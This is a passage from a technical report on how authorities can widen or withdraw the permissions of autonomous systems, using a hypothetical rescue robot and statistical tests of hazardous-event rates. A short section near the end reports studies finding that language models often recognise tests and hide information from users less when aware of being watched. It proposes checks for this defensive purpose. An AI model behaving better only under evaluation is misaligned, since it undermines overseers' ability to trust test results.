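- **Record the reason twice.** Uber's operators had ten seconds to mark a takeover as "Critical" if the situation was potentially hazardous, or "Autonomy" if it was not. A quick label like this is useful, but independent reviewers should check it against the recordings. The operator in Tempe told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its records showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes.
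- **Hold the system responsible for what happens soon after a takeover.** In Tempe, the software disengaged 0.02 seconds before the impact. A rule that counted only crashes with the software in control would have left this one out. NHTSA's crash-reporting order counts a system as involved if it was active within 30 seconds of the crash.
- **Count harm caused by the intervention.** In an earlier incident, an Uber operator swerved to avoid an oncoming car and hit a parked one. This wasn't necessarily the software's fault, but it still counts against the safety of the supervised test.
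- **Stop the clock.** If a medic takes over ten minutes into an hour-long mission, the robot has earned credit for ten minutes of work, not an hour.
- **Look for missed interventions.** Reviewers should also search recordings of missions in which nobody intervened, since a supervisor who wasn't looking produces a clean log.

Planted errors help with the last of these. If a medic stops 34 of 40 planted errors, or 85%, and also stops 17 real ones, the robot probably made about 17 / 0.85 = 20 real errors, three of which the medic missed. The estimate will be too low if real errors are harder to spot than planted ones.

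Suppose that in 400 missions, the robot causes two hazardous events, and supervisors intervene for safety reasons in another 30 missions. With supervision, the rate of hazardous events was 2 in 400, or 0.5%. Without it, the rate could have been anywhere from 0.5%, if all 30 interventions were unnecessary, to 32 in 400, or 8%. The supervised rate measures how safe the current arrangement is, but an authority that wants to reduce supervision needs the unsupervised rate, and a range from 0.5% to 8% is too wide to be of much use.

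Replaying the interventions in simulation can narrow the uncertainty about what would have happened if the supervisor had not taken over. Testers recreate the scene a few seconds before the takeover and let the same version of the software continue. They should repeat each replay with small changes in friction, timing and the casualty's movements, much as Volvo varied Herzberg's path. After the takeover, the recorded images show the results of a human's actions, as in a shadow run, so the simulator has to generate what the robot would have seen if the software had stayed in control.

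Say that 12 of the 30 replays end in a hazardous event. Some of the other 18 interventions may still have been necessary, because the simulator makes errors too. Testers can measure its error rates by replaying scenes with a known outcome, such as exercises in which a dummy fell. Suppose the simulator reproduces 60% of real hazardous events and wrongly predicts a hazardous event in 5% of harmless scenes. If *h* of the 30 interventions prevented a hazardous event, the expected number of replays that end in one is 0.6*h* + 0.05(30 − *h*). Setting this equal to 12 gives *h* ≈ 19.

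Even the estimate of 19 is uncertain. If the 60% comes from only 20 known events, of which the simulator reproduced 12, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. At 81%, about 14 of the interventions prevented a hazardous event. At 36%, the formula gives more than 30, so testers can't rule out that all 30 did. Until they have more known events to check the simulator against, they should assume that all 30 prevented a hazardous event when they consider reducing supervision.

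Fortune reported that Uber told investigators its revised software, in a replay of the crash, would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. The replay is useful evidence that the engineers fixed the fault they were looking for. But they already knew how the crash had happened, so it is weak evidence of how the new software would handle a different pedestrian. The rescue robot's developer should therefore keep every intervention on the record of the version that caused it, even after a new version passes the replay.

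## Working out how many missions each stage needs

A hundred supervised missions without a hazardous event are only weak evidence that such events are rare. A rescue robot that caused one in every 200 missions on average would still have a 61% chance of completing the hundred without one. Before each stage, the authority therefore has to decide what rate of hazardous events it would accept, then work out how many missions it would take to show that the robot's rate is lower.

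### The zero-event test

If the robot causes a hazardous event in a fraction *r* of its missions, and the missions don't affect one another, it gets through *N* missions without an event with probability (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>. This is close to *e*<sup>−*Nr*</sup> when *r* is small. Testers want a robot with *r* exactly at the limit to have only a 5% chance of passing. Setting *e*<sup>−*Nr*</sup> = 0.05 gives *Nr* = ln 20 ≈ 3, so they need about 3/*r* missions without an event, or about 3,000 missions for a limit of 1 in 1,000.

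Testers who get this result can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit, meaning that a robot at or above the limit would have passed at most 5% of the time. The chance that the robot is safe may not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely that was before the test. The same formula gives the 1.5% (3/200) in the earlier shadow triage example, where reviewers found no dangerous errors in 200 decisions.

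Requiring 99% confidence takes more missions, because a robot at the limit can then have at most a 1% chance of passing. That gives *Nr* = ln 100 ≈ 4.6, or about 4,600 missions for a limit of 1 in 1,000.

If one event occurs, testers need more missions to support the same claim. The chance of at most one event is *e*<sup>−*Nr*</sup>(1 + *Nr*), which falls to 5% when *Nr* ≈ 4.74. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, they therefore need 4,744 missions.

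Good robots can also fail these tests:

| Robot's true rate | Chance of passing with no event in 3,000 missions | Chance of passing with at most one event in 4,744 missions |
|---|---|---|
| At the limit of 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 5% |
| Half the limit | 22% | 31% |
| A tenth of the limit | 74% | 92% |
| A hundredth of the limit | 97% | 99.9% |

A developer whose robot only just meets the limit will almost certainly fail the test, so the developer benefits from building a robot that is much safer than the authority requires. A test that allows one event needs 58% more missions than one that allows none, but it is much less likely to reject a robot that is ten times better than the limit.

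Testers have to choose between the two tests before they start. If they plan for zero events and extend the test to 4,744 missions only after an event occurs, a robot at the limit passes 7.6% of the time. Each further extension would raise this figure.

*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* points out that the count is valid only if the software stays exactly the same throughout, the operating conditions match the intended future use, and testers detect every failure. If reviewers notice only 80% of hazardous events, they need 3/(0.8*r*) = 3.75/*r* missions. Missions in which a supervisor intervened count as event-free only under the scoring rules described earlier, and a software change can set the count back.

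### A timetable for ten robots

Suppose a rescue service has ten robots and each goes on two missions a week, for a total of 1,040 missions a year. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, the zero-event test takes 2.9 years, or 4.6 years if the test allows one event. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, the zero-event test takes about 29 years, and the robots would be obsolete by then.

These times apply to searching, which the robot does on every mission. For other capabilities, testers can count only the missions in which the robot uses them. The table shows how long the zero-event test takes if the robot applies a tourniquet on one mission in ten and moves someone on one in fifty.

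| Capability | Uses a year | Limit of 1 in 100 | Limit of 1 in 1,000 | Limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | 1,040 | 15 weeks | 2.9 years | 29 years |
| Applying a tourniquet | 104 | 2.9 years | 29 years | 288 years |
| Moving people | 21 | 14 years | 144 years | 1,440 years |

Evidence therefore accumulates most slowly for the most dangerous capability. An authority could accept a looser limit for moving people if the robot moves only casualties who would probably die without it. A limit of 1 in 10 would require 29 moves without a hazardous event, which would take about 1.4 years. The authority could not use those moves to justify moving casualties whom a crew could reach.

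More robots help only if there are more damaged buildings to send them to, whereas a company with more cars can drive more miles. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of RAND calculated that a driverless car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as a human driver. This is the zero-event test again, with a limit of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Strigini (2021) notes that 100 cars driving continuously at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. When fleets were small, the calculation became a standard argument against relying on road tests, but 10,000 cars driving at the same pace would need only about six and a half weeks.

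The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) already uses flight tests as part of approving some drones. Its criteria for the Flirtey F4.5, a delivery drone, include tests of durability and reliability. The agency first proposed basing these tests on the population density below the drone, but the final criteria (FAA, 2022) base them on the limits of the drone's operating environment. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Development of a Durability and Reliability Flight Demonstration Program* (2020) assumes that the manufacturer has finished the design and is flying a stable version, which the zero-event test also requires.

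If testers count flight hours instead of missions, the same formula applies, so 1,000 hours without an event support an upper limit of about one event per 333 hours. Readers also need to know which failures the testers counted. In a later notice, the FAA (2024) rejected a pilots' association's more specific proposals, such as requiring aircraft to detect and avoid other aircraft, because it thought its general language covered them.

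### Updating the estimate after each batch

The zero-event test gives a result at the end, but it doesn't help the authority decide whether to allow another hundred missions now. To decide that, the authority can assign a probability to each possible rate and revise these probabilities as results come in. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer, 2017) does this with the Gamma-Poisson model.

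The Poisson part gives the probability of each number of events for a known rate, assuming that events are independent. The Gamma part describes what testers believe about the unknown rate. It has parameters α and β, and its average is α/β. After observing *k* events in *n* missions, testers replace α with α + *k* and β with β + *n*.

A flat prior, which spreads belief evenly over all rates, has α = 1 and β = 0. After *N* missions without an event, the probability that the rate is below *r* is 1 − *e*<sup>−*Nr*</sup>. Reaching 95% takes about 3/*r* missions with no events and 4.74/*r* with one, the same numbers as before.

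Other starting beliefs can give very different answers. In one of the paper's examples, earlier experience suggests a rate of half the limit, with a variance of 0.1 in units where the limit is 1, which gives α = 2.5 and β = 5. If one unit of testing is 1,000 rescue missions, this belief is like having already seen 2.5 events in 5,000 missions. Before the first mission, an authority that accepted it would already be about 92% sure that the robot met a limit of 1 in 1,000, and would need only 535 event-free missions to reach 95%. Nearly all of that confidence would come from the earlier experience, which might be simulation or work with a different robot. Morton and colleagues say that anyone who uses the model seriously has to justify the starting belief.

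### How quickly exposure can grow

The same model can estimate the risk of the next stage. After *N* event-free missions and a flat prior, the belief about the rate λ has density *Ne*<sup>−*N*λ</sup>. For a given λ, the chance of no event in the next *m* missions is *e*<sup>−*m*λ</sup>. Averaging over all possible rates gives:

∫ *Ne*<sup>−*N*λ</sup> *e*<sup>−*m*λ</sup> dλ = *N*/(*N* + *m*), with λ running from 0 to infinity.

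If the robots have completed 1,000 missions without an event, the chance of an event in the next 1,000 is 50%. An authority that accepts only a 10% risk can allow *m* = *N*/9 more missions, or about 111. It can therefore increase the total by about 11% at each stage.

Smaller steps don't reduce the overall risk involved in reaching a given number of missions. About seven steps of 11% double the number of missions, and the chance of an event during those steps is still about half. But small steps let the authority study the records after each one and stop if something looks wrong.

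A flat prior is also very pessimistic. Before any mission, it makes a rate between 10% and 20% a hundred times as likely as a rate below 1 in 1,000. An authority that believed this would not have sent the robot to a real casualty. The formula is a good check on overconfidence, but an authority that has seen good results in exercises and shadow decisions can reasonably expect fewer events than the formula predicts.

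### Choosing the size of each batch

Morton and colleagues use the Gamma-Poisson model to calculate how much a developer should test in each quarter of a year. The developer earns a reward when the evidence shows, with enough confidence, that the rate of hazardous events is below the limit, and incurs a penalty for each event. For every possible record of tests and events, they calculate how many further tests give the best expected result. They start with the last quarter and work backward, using the value of each possible record in the following quarter.

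The calculation depends on the chance of each number of events in the next batch. The paper calculates this with Equation 9, which appears inconsistent with the rest of the model. If all tests share one unknown, fixed rate, the chance of no events in *n* tests is (β/(β + *n*))<sup>α</sup>. Equation 9 gives (β/(β + 1))<sup>*n*α</sup>, which is correct if each test's rate is drawn separately from the Gamma distribution. But the updating rule would then be wrong, because it treats all the tests as evidence about the same rate.

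The two formulas predict the same average number of events but can differ greatly on the chance of no events in a series of tests. In one of the paper's examples, a system had two events in its first test, and the limit is one event per test. The paper's basic version sets α = 2 and β = 1, which is more lenient than a flat prior, where α would be 3. Four more tests without an event would be enough for 95% confidence. The chance of four such tests is (1/5)<sup>2</sup> = 4% if the rate is fixed, but (1/2)<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.4% under equation 9, where the rate changes every time. The chance is higher with a fixed rate because a rate that happens to be low stays low for all four tests, while a changing rate may be high in any of them.

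This affects the paper's first result, that a developer who cares only about the current quarter should stop testing once the observed rate exceeds the limit. The paper calculates that, at 95% confidence, more testing would be worthwhile only if approval were worth at least 1,800 times as much as avoiding one hazardous event. In the example, four more tests would cause eight events on average. With a fixed rate and a 4% chance of success, those tests become worthwhile when approval is worth 8/0.04 = 200 times as much as avoiding one event. The paper's threshold seems to be at least nine times too high. The advice still makes sense when a hazardous event could be a death, but less clearly so for near misses.

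The other results concern programs that last several quarters:

- Patient developers test in smaller batches but continue in more situations. When a reward next quarter was worth half as much as one now, the average batch was 3.20 tests, and testing was worthwhile for 9% of the possible records. When the two were worth the same, the figures were 2.16 tests and 13%.
- Developers should test most when the observed rate is low but they have done few tests.
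- Testing can be worthwhile even when the observed rate is above the limit, if the developer expects to improve the system or has good evidence from elsewhere. Without either, it never was in the paper's basic example.
- Earlier experience can increase the number of tests. A system that seemed only 10% better than the limit needed more testing if the earlier evidence was moderately uncertain.

A corrected calculation would probably preserve the general advice, though the exact schedules could change. A rescue service should also check whose interests the schedule serves, because the developer gets the reward for approval while casualties suffer the hazardous events. The authority, rather than the developer, should therefore decide how heavily the calculation weighs a hazardous event, and should limit the size of each batch.

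### Ways to need fewer missions

#### Conservative Bayesian methods

Testers usually know something about a system before they run it, but seldom enough to justify a complete probability distribution. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask for only two main inputs. One is an engineering goal ε, which is much stricter than the limit *r*. The other is the probability θ that the system already meets the goal. The method then makes the most pessimistic assumption that fits these inputs. If there are no events, it assumes that the system is either exactly at the goal or just above the limit. Reaching 95% confidence then takes

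*N* = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (*r* − ε)

event-free missions. For the rescue robot, suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000 and the goal is 1 in 100,000:

- If θ is 90%, the robot needs 755 missions, or about nine months.
- If θ is 50%, it needs about 2,970, almost the same as in the zero-event test.
- If θ is 10%, it needs about 5,190, or five years.

The same formula reduces Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to 69 million if θ is 90%, but raises them to 476 million if θ is 10%.

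The method therefore saves time only if, before its first real mission, the robot is already more likely than not to meet the goal. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on how often similarly verified systems turned out to be as good as intended, and on safety subsystems simple enough to verify. Rescue robots have no such history. A developer might justify 90% for a monitor that limits pulling force, but could hardly do so for the software that decides whether a casualty's neck is injured.

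A single event can also cancel the saving. If the lowest rate any such robot could have is one in a million, one event raises the number of missions needed from 755 to about 7,700, which is more than the 4,744 needed for the ordinary test.

#### Confidence built on past safe operation

An authority often needs to know only whether the next year is likely to be safe. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how much longer a system can operate before the chance of a mishap becomes too high. They start with the probability that the system has no dangerous design faults, and assume the worst about how often it would fail if it had any.

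If the probability of having no faults is 90%, a system that has completed 1,000 missions without a mishap has at least a 95% chance of completing another 3,000. With a flat prior, the chance would be only 25%. If the probability of having no faults is 50%, the system has at least a 95% chance of completing about 200 more missions.

A growing fleet uses up these missions faster. If the number of robots stays constant, one year without a mishap covers the next three. If robots enter service at a steady rate, starting from none, the total number of missions grows with the square of time. The total therefore quadruples when the time doubles, so one year without a mishap covers only the next year. In one of the paper's examples, a company tests five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month, which cuts the covered period to 10 months. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps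 it above 15 months.

Bishop and colleagues don't think most systems that rely on machine learning have a real chance of being free of faults. They suggest instead using a failure rate too low to matter over the period in question, though the predictions then hold only for a limited time. They also question confidence based on careful development. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. A single mishap removes all the confidence their basic method provides, which seems right for a method that starts by assuming there may be no faults.

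#### Near misses and milder events

The rescue robot's count of hazardous events already includes near misses. Suppose the authority mainly wants to prevent deaths and accepts at most one death per 100,000 missions. If it counted only deaths, it would need 300,000 missions without a death, which would take 288 years. If at most one hazardous event in 100 is fatal, a limit of one hazardous event per 1,000 missions gives the same protection and can be tested in 2.9 years.

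The saving depends on the assumption that 1 in 100 hazardous events is fatal, and testers would have to see hundreds of hazardous events to check that ratio. If 1 in 10 were fatal, a robot that met the limit could kill ten times as many people as the authority expected. Measures of milder events are even less reliable. Zhao and colleagues advise against basing safety claims on a decline in takeovers by human drivers, although they consider the trend useful for planning.

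Testers also need to record what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider software that decides whether an autonomous vehicle is in danger. If the log doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed dangers, even an analyst who tries to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. The rescue robot's log should therefore separate needless stops by its monitor from the times the monitor should have stopped the robot but didn't.

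#### Deliberate sampling of hard conditions

If the robot mostly fails in heavy dust, and only 1% of missions involve heavy dust, testers learn little from the other 99%. They could instead stage 1,000 exercises, half of them in heavy dust. If 25 of the 500 dusty exercises end in a hazardous event and none of the others do, the raw rate is 2.5%. This is too high for real missions because heavy dust is 50 times as common in the exercises. The corrected estimate is 1% × 25/500 = 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000.

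DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a general version of this correction, called importance sampling. Testers first use a statistical model to search for conditions close to the line between safety and failure. They then sample those conditions heavily and weight each result by how often its conditions occur in real operation. In two case studies, adaptive cruise control and a small drone, the method gave tighter bounds than ordinary random testing.

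In the rescue example, the 500 exercises without heavy dust produced no events, but they rule out only rates above 3/500, or 0.6%, in those conditions, which is six times the robot's limit. The exercises measure the danger from dust well, but the authority still needs thousands of ordinary missions to rule out other dangers. DNV recommends drawing some of the tests from the normal mix of conditions and cautions that the result also depends on a realistic test setup and a correct estimate of that mix.

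Arief, Glynn and Zhao (2018), in *An Accelerated Approach to Safely and Efficiently Test Pre-Production Autonomous Vehicles*, add a safety rule. They divide driving into 128 combinations of route and time of day. Their method considers only combinations whose estimated risk is acceptable, and picks the one from which testers can expect to learn most. Riskier combinations become available as the estimates improve. In a calculation based on recorded driving, the method took 100 outings, while random choices took 564.

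The researchers used no autonomous car, and they based their calculation on close encounters, which are much more common than injuries. They warn of "local confidence", where the results hold only for the conditions selected for testing. A rescue service can't choose its emergencies, so it would have to sample hard conditions in exercises or simulation.

### Many rare causes

The zero-event test puts an upper bound on the total rate of hazardous events, however many faults the robot has. The number of faults matters once the developer starts to fix them.

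Suppose the robot causes one hazardous event in every 1,000 missions. If a single fault is responsible, the developer can solve the problem by correcting it. But the same rate could come from 1,000 different faults, each of which causes an event once in a million missions. After 5,000 missions, the developer would have seen about five events, almost certainly with five different causes. It could fix all five and truthfully report that it had corrected the cause of every event it saw, but the rate would only have fallen from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,005.

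Testers can look for this pattern by checking whether causes repeat. The Good–Turing estimate puts the chance that the next mission brings an event with a new cause at roughly the number of causes seen exactly once, divided by the number of missions. Five causes seen once each in 5,000 missions give 5/5,000, or 1 in 1,000, so the fixes have made almost no difference. If all five events had the same cause, the estimate would be zero, meaning that new causes are too rare to measure in 5,000 missions.

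Five events give a rough estimate, and testers have to decide what counts as the same cause. The software also has to stay unchanged while they count, because a cause the developer has removed can't occur again.

Most of the shortcuts work badly when there are many rare causes of failure. Testers can stage exercises in dust, but not in hundreds of conditions that nobody has thought of. A high probability that the system has no faults is also hard to defend. In the test-scheduling model, the system improves in proportion to the amount of testing, which is too optimistic if each test reveals only a tiny part of the problem. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to a machine-learning system may bring diminishing gains, or even make its failure rate rise and fall without any lasting decline.

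Missions that share a cause provide less evidence than the same number of independent missions. Suppose one earthquake in 20 leaves a kind of rubble in which the robot usually injures people. If the robots go on 300 missions after each of three earthquakes, they have an 86% chance of never encountering that rubble. The authority would then see 900 clean missions but have only three independent observations relevant to this danger. By the 3/*r* rule, it would need about 60 earthquakes.

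*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests (2022)* analyzes how doubts about whether tests are independent affect a conservative assessment. In one of its examples, confidence in the software eventually falls as the run of successes grows, because an extremely long run may suggest that the tests are repeating one another. This fall doesn't happen if the software has a real chance of being free of faults.

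### Changing surroundings

Even a correct count can also mislead the authority about the next stage if the mix of missions changes. Suppose the robot causes a hazardous event once in 10,000 missions in brick houses and once in 100 in concrete buildings. If 2,900 of its first 3,000 missions are in brick houses, its average rate is about 1 in 2,300, well below a limit of 1 in 1,000, and it has a 27% chance of passing the zero-event test. If the service later sends the same robot to equal numbers of both, the rate rises to about 1 in 200.

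The authority could require the robot to meet the limit separately in each type of building. For brick houses, concrete apartment blocks and factories, that would take 9,000 missions, or almost nine years even if the emergencies were evenly divided among them. Reusing some of the earlier evidence would require far fewer missions.

Zhao and colleagues examine this problem for a driverless car that has driven 69 million miles without a fatality in one city and then moves to another. If it is certain that the new city is no more dangerous, the car needs no further miles to support the same claim. If there is a 1% chance that the new city is more dangerous, the car needs another 19 million miles, and if there is a 20% chance, it needs another 170 million. The last figure is larger than 69 million because the strong initial confidence in the car applied only to the first city.

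In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. They assume a 90% chance that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and an 80% chance that the failure rate in each season is at most a tenth of the limit of 1 in 1,000. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds very little, because it can't remove the remaining doubt about whether summer is more dangerous.

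At that rate, a year of clean missions in one type of building would save the rescue service about six weeks of testing in another. The service can count on this saving only if it has good reason to believe that the new buildings are no more dangerous. Staged testing usually moves from easier surroundings to harder ones, so the authority should plan for nearly the full number of missions again whenever it lets the robot into more difficult buildings.

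## Widening the system's permission, or withdrawing it

By the end of a stage, the rescue robot has a record of missions, interventions and hazardous events. At the gate, an authority compares this record with the criteria it set beforehand and decides whether to widen, keep or withdraw the robot's permission.

### What happens at a gate

Suppose the robot may search brick houses, and the next stage would add concrete apartment blocks. The authority accepts one hazardous event in 1,000 missions and has chosen the test that allows one event in 4,744 missions. Its criteria might look like this:

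| Outcome | Criteria | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Widen | At most one event in 4,744 missions, with a known cause, and supervisors stopped at least 90% of planted errors | The robot starts on concrete blocks under closer supervision |
| Hold | Too few missions so far, a second event, or an event that nobody can explain | The robot keeps searching brick houses while testers investigate |
| Withdraw | Three events in a block of 500 missions, or one event that reveals a fault likely to injure someone again | The robot stops searching until the authority has reviewed the case |

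A robot exactly at the limit would have three or more events in a given block of 500 missions only about 1.4% of the time, so three events are good evidence that something is wrong. Withdrawing permission should take less evidence than widening it, because people remain exposed to a faulty robot while the authority waits for proof, and the authority can restore a permission it withdrew by mistake. But somebody may die in the meantime because no robot came, so the review needs a deadline.

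The gates that car companies use are less formal. Song and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners. One judged results against requirements set before the test campaign, and another described staggered releases with mileage targets. Two relied partly on engineering experience when they couldn't tell whether they had tested enough, and two said that time and resources influence how much they test. Nobody reported a generally effective way to define "safe enough". The researchers found seven of the nine through their own contacts, so the interviews don't show how common these practices are.

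Song and colleagues combine these practices into a checklist for what they call evidence gates. The checklist covers whether the scenarios were realistic, whether the simulator suited its purpose, and whether the software in the vehicle behaves like the version the developers tested. One interviewee explained that a model can behave differently after engineers convert it to run on a vehicle's limited computer. No company has yet tried the whole checklist in a project.

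A drawback of fixing criteria in advance is that developers will aim at whatever the authority measures. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that numerical targets in policy encourage this and soon go out of date, and it recommends policy that specifies outcomes and processes instead. The two approaches are compatible if the law requires a gate and names who runs it, while the authority sets the numbers for each stage. The authority can revise them between stages, but not after it has seen the results.

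The developer should supply the evidence but not make the decision, since it has money at stake. The rescue service isn't neutral either, because its crews may badly want the robot. The person who decides should not answer to anyone responsible for the budget or schedule. That person should also have access to the original recordings and the power to stop the robot without asking permission.

That independence matters most in an emergency. The guidebook describes a hypothetical system that commanders want for an upcoming operation. Testers have not tried it in some of the expected conditions, and it has already behaved in unintended ways, but using it at once might save lives. The guidebook leaves open whether using it would be ethical. For the rescue robot, the authority could decide beforehand who may grant an exception for a single mission. Such an exception should not count as passing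 a gate, or each emergency would permanently widen the permission.

### Deciding before the evidence is complete

The tests in the previous section can take years. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) describes the circular problem that results. Only large-scale use can show how safe a driverless car is, but a developer cannot justify large-scale use without knowing this. A common standard is *positive risk balance*, meaning that the car causes less harm than human drivers would. Before release, a developer can predict that the car will meet this standard but cannot confirm it.

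Their example is a developer with 100 million miles of recorded driving, 10 billion simulated miles based on those recordings, and 10 million miles of road tests. A dangerous situation that arises once in 100 million miles on average has a 37% chance of never occurring in the recordings and a 90% chance of never occurring in the road tests. One such situation would hardly matter, but if there are 200, the cars will meet one every 500,000 miles on average.

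Koopman and Wagner propose *positive trust balance* as a basis for deciding anyway. It has four parts:

- Analysis, simulation and testing, as far as practicable, to support a reasonable expectation that the car is safe enough
- Rigorous engineering, which includes following established safety standards and keeping validation data out of training
- Feedback from operation, including near misses, to correct faults and reduce the uncertainty
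- A safety culture strong enough that the company acts on what it learns

The developer may start with less confidence in the system's safety if it accepts stricter monitoring. But Koopman and Wagner say the developer must not release a car it suspects is unsafe, or set low standards at first on the grounds that later updates will fix the faults.

The proposal suits staged testing, because each gate requires a reasonable expectation only about the next step. But it doesn't specify how much monitoring makes up for how much missing evidence, and outsiders can judge test results far more easily than a company's culture. A developer that runs short of money may also neglect the monitoring it promised. An authority can partly address these problems by attaching conditions to the permission. For example, the permission could cover only the next 111 missions, the number calculated earlier for a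 10% risk after 1,000 clean ones, and lapse if the developer is late with an incident report.

### Four ways to widen a permission

An authority can widen a system's permission by adding a capability, a place or more robots, or by reducing supervision. Each change leaves different parts of the old record useful.

| Change | Evidence that carries over | What needs new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New capability | Moving through buildings, obeying stop commands, and shadow decisions about the new task | Physical contact, and handovers to and from the new task |
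| New place | Mechanical reliability, and behavior in conditions that both places share | Sensing and movement wherever the places differ |
| More units | The rate of events per mission, if the software, hardware and missions stay the same | Faults that strike many robots at once, and the load on remote staff |
| Less supervision | Exercises in which nobody was allowed to intervene | What the robot does on real missions when nobody corrects it |

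#### A new capability

Suppose the robot has completed 3,000 clean searches and is now allowed to apply tourniquets. The searches are good evidence that it can reach a casualty without disturbing the rubble, unless the tourniquet equipment changes its weight or shape. But the searches provide no evidence that it can tighten a strap on a moving leg, so the count for tourniquets starts at zero. Good shadow decisions can justify starting the count, but they can't replace it. Applying a tourniquet also keeps the robot beside the casualty for longer than a quick search, which exposes both to a risk from falling debris that the searches didn't test.

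Users can add a capability without putting it through a gate. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings, which crews learned to use against moving vehicles. Firefighters might discover that the robot's arm can hold up a sagging door frame. Using it that way may be a good idea, but nobody has tested what happens when the frame gives way. Reviewers should search the mission records for unplanned uses, then either forbid them or put them through a gate.

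#### A new place

As the previous section showed, a clean record in one place may do little to reduce the testing needed in another. Testers can make more use of the record by listing what differs between the two places and checking each difference. The guidebook mentions a ground vehicle built for marked American roads that has to drive on the left in the United Kingdom, and a surveillance aircraft that relies on GPS but is sent to a war where GPS is unavailable. The old record would remain useful for the vehicle's brakes and the aircraft's engine, but not for lane-keeping or navigation.

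Concrete would weaken the rescue robot's radio signal, as it does for the delivery drone that Bakirtzis and colleagues describe. Before the robot's first mission in an apartment block, testers could measure the signal throughout a concrete training building, then cut the link on the stairs and see whether the robot stops safely. For its first missions in apartment blocks, the robot should then return to the level of supervision it had when it started in brick houses.

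A robot's surroundings can change even if it stays in the same place. A cold winter alters what its thermal camera detects, and a city may start to build with new materials. The operating domain should specify such conditions, so that the robot must pass the gate again when they change.

#### More units

At one event per 1,000 missions, ten robots that together run 1,040 missions a year cause about one event a year, and 500 robots cause about 52. The authority need not refuse a larger fleet for this reason alone, because the risk to each casualty is the same and the robots also rescue more people. A larger fleet can also complete a stricter test sooner, so the authority could tighten the limit as the fleet grows. Testing for a limit of 1 in 10,000 would take ten robots 29 years, but it would take 500 robots about seven months if there were enough emergencies.

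A large fleet can also fail in ways that a small one cannot. On December 20, 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across San Francisco, and some of Waymo's robotaxis stopped and blocked traffic. Waymo explained that the cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up. With only a few robotaxis on the road, staff would probably have answered in time.

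Rescue robots could overload their medics in the same way. If 100 robots each need a remote medic for three minutes an hour, five medics are busy on average, and a service with ten can cope. If thick dust after an earthquake raises each robot's need to 12 minutes an hour, the robots need 20 medics. Testers should rehearse a day like this before the fleet grows, with simulated robots making most of the requests.

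#### Less supervision

Testers can reuse less evidence for this step than for any other. In the earlier example of 400 supervised missions, the rate without supervision could have been anywhere from 0.5% to 8%. The Department of Defense guidebook calls for testing a system both with and without human involvement, including cases where a safeguard relies on a person to step in and nobody does. For the rescue robot, this means exercises with dummies in which the medic is not allowed to intervene. The authority should let a medic on a real mission check less often only if the robot does well in these exercises, and the runtime monitor should stay on throughout.

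Language models make this step harder to judge. Some robots already plan their actions in words, and a developer might use a general language model for this. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. The best model scored 0.83 and the human baseline scored 0.92, where guessing scores 0.5. Newer models may well do better.

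Recognizing a test matters because it can change how a model behaves. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found evidence that models engaged in less covert misbehavior, such as hiding relevant information from the user, when they were aware of being tested.

Neither study involved robots, but mannequins and an attentive medic would be obvious signs of a test, and the authority is about to reduce the medic's attention. Testers can compare the robot's decisions in exercises with its decisions in similar real missions. They can also vary how closely the medic supervises without giving the robot's software any sign of the change. If the robot's decisions get worse when the signs of a test disappear, the exercises are not a sound basis for reducing supervision.

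### What a software update does to the evidence

Strictly speaking, the record belongs to the version of the software that produced it. Testers have three ways to deal with an update.

The safest option is to restart the mission count after every update. But if the ten robots receive two updates a year, each version completes about 520 missions. Even with no events, that supports an upper limit of only about 1 event in 173 missions, so the evidence would never support a limit of 1 in 1,000. Koopman and Wagner make the same point about cars, arguing that repeating all the road testing before every update would probably be too expensive.

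It takes less testing to run regression tests and keep the old count if the system passes. These tests find old faults that have returned, but only in situations that someone thought to include. They can also miss occasional faults. If a new fault makes the robot drop a dummy in 1% of attempts at a certain lift, a single run will miss it 99% of the time, and testers need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. One practitioner whom Song and colleagues interviewed described intermittent critical failures that were hard to reproduce even under identical conditions.

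Engineers can reduce the testing needed after a software change by keeping safety-critical code apart from the rest, which the Department of Defense guidebook calls code isolation. A change to the screen that displays the robot's map would then need only brief tests, while a change to the grip controller would need thorough ones. This requires modular software. If one large neural network handles everything from camera image to movement, there is no noncritical part to isolate.

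The third way is to carry over part of the count, based on a bound on how much harm the update could do. Suppose the new version is at most *k* times as dangerous as the old one. If the new version's rate is *r*, the old version's rate was at least *r*/*k*. The chance of *N* clean missions with the old version and *n* with the new one is then at most

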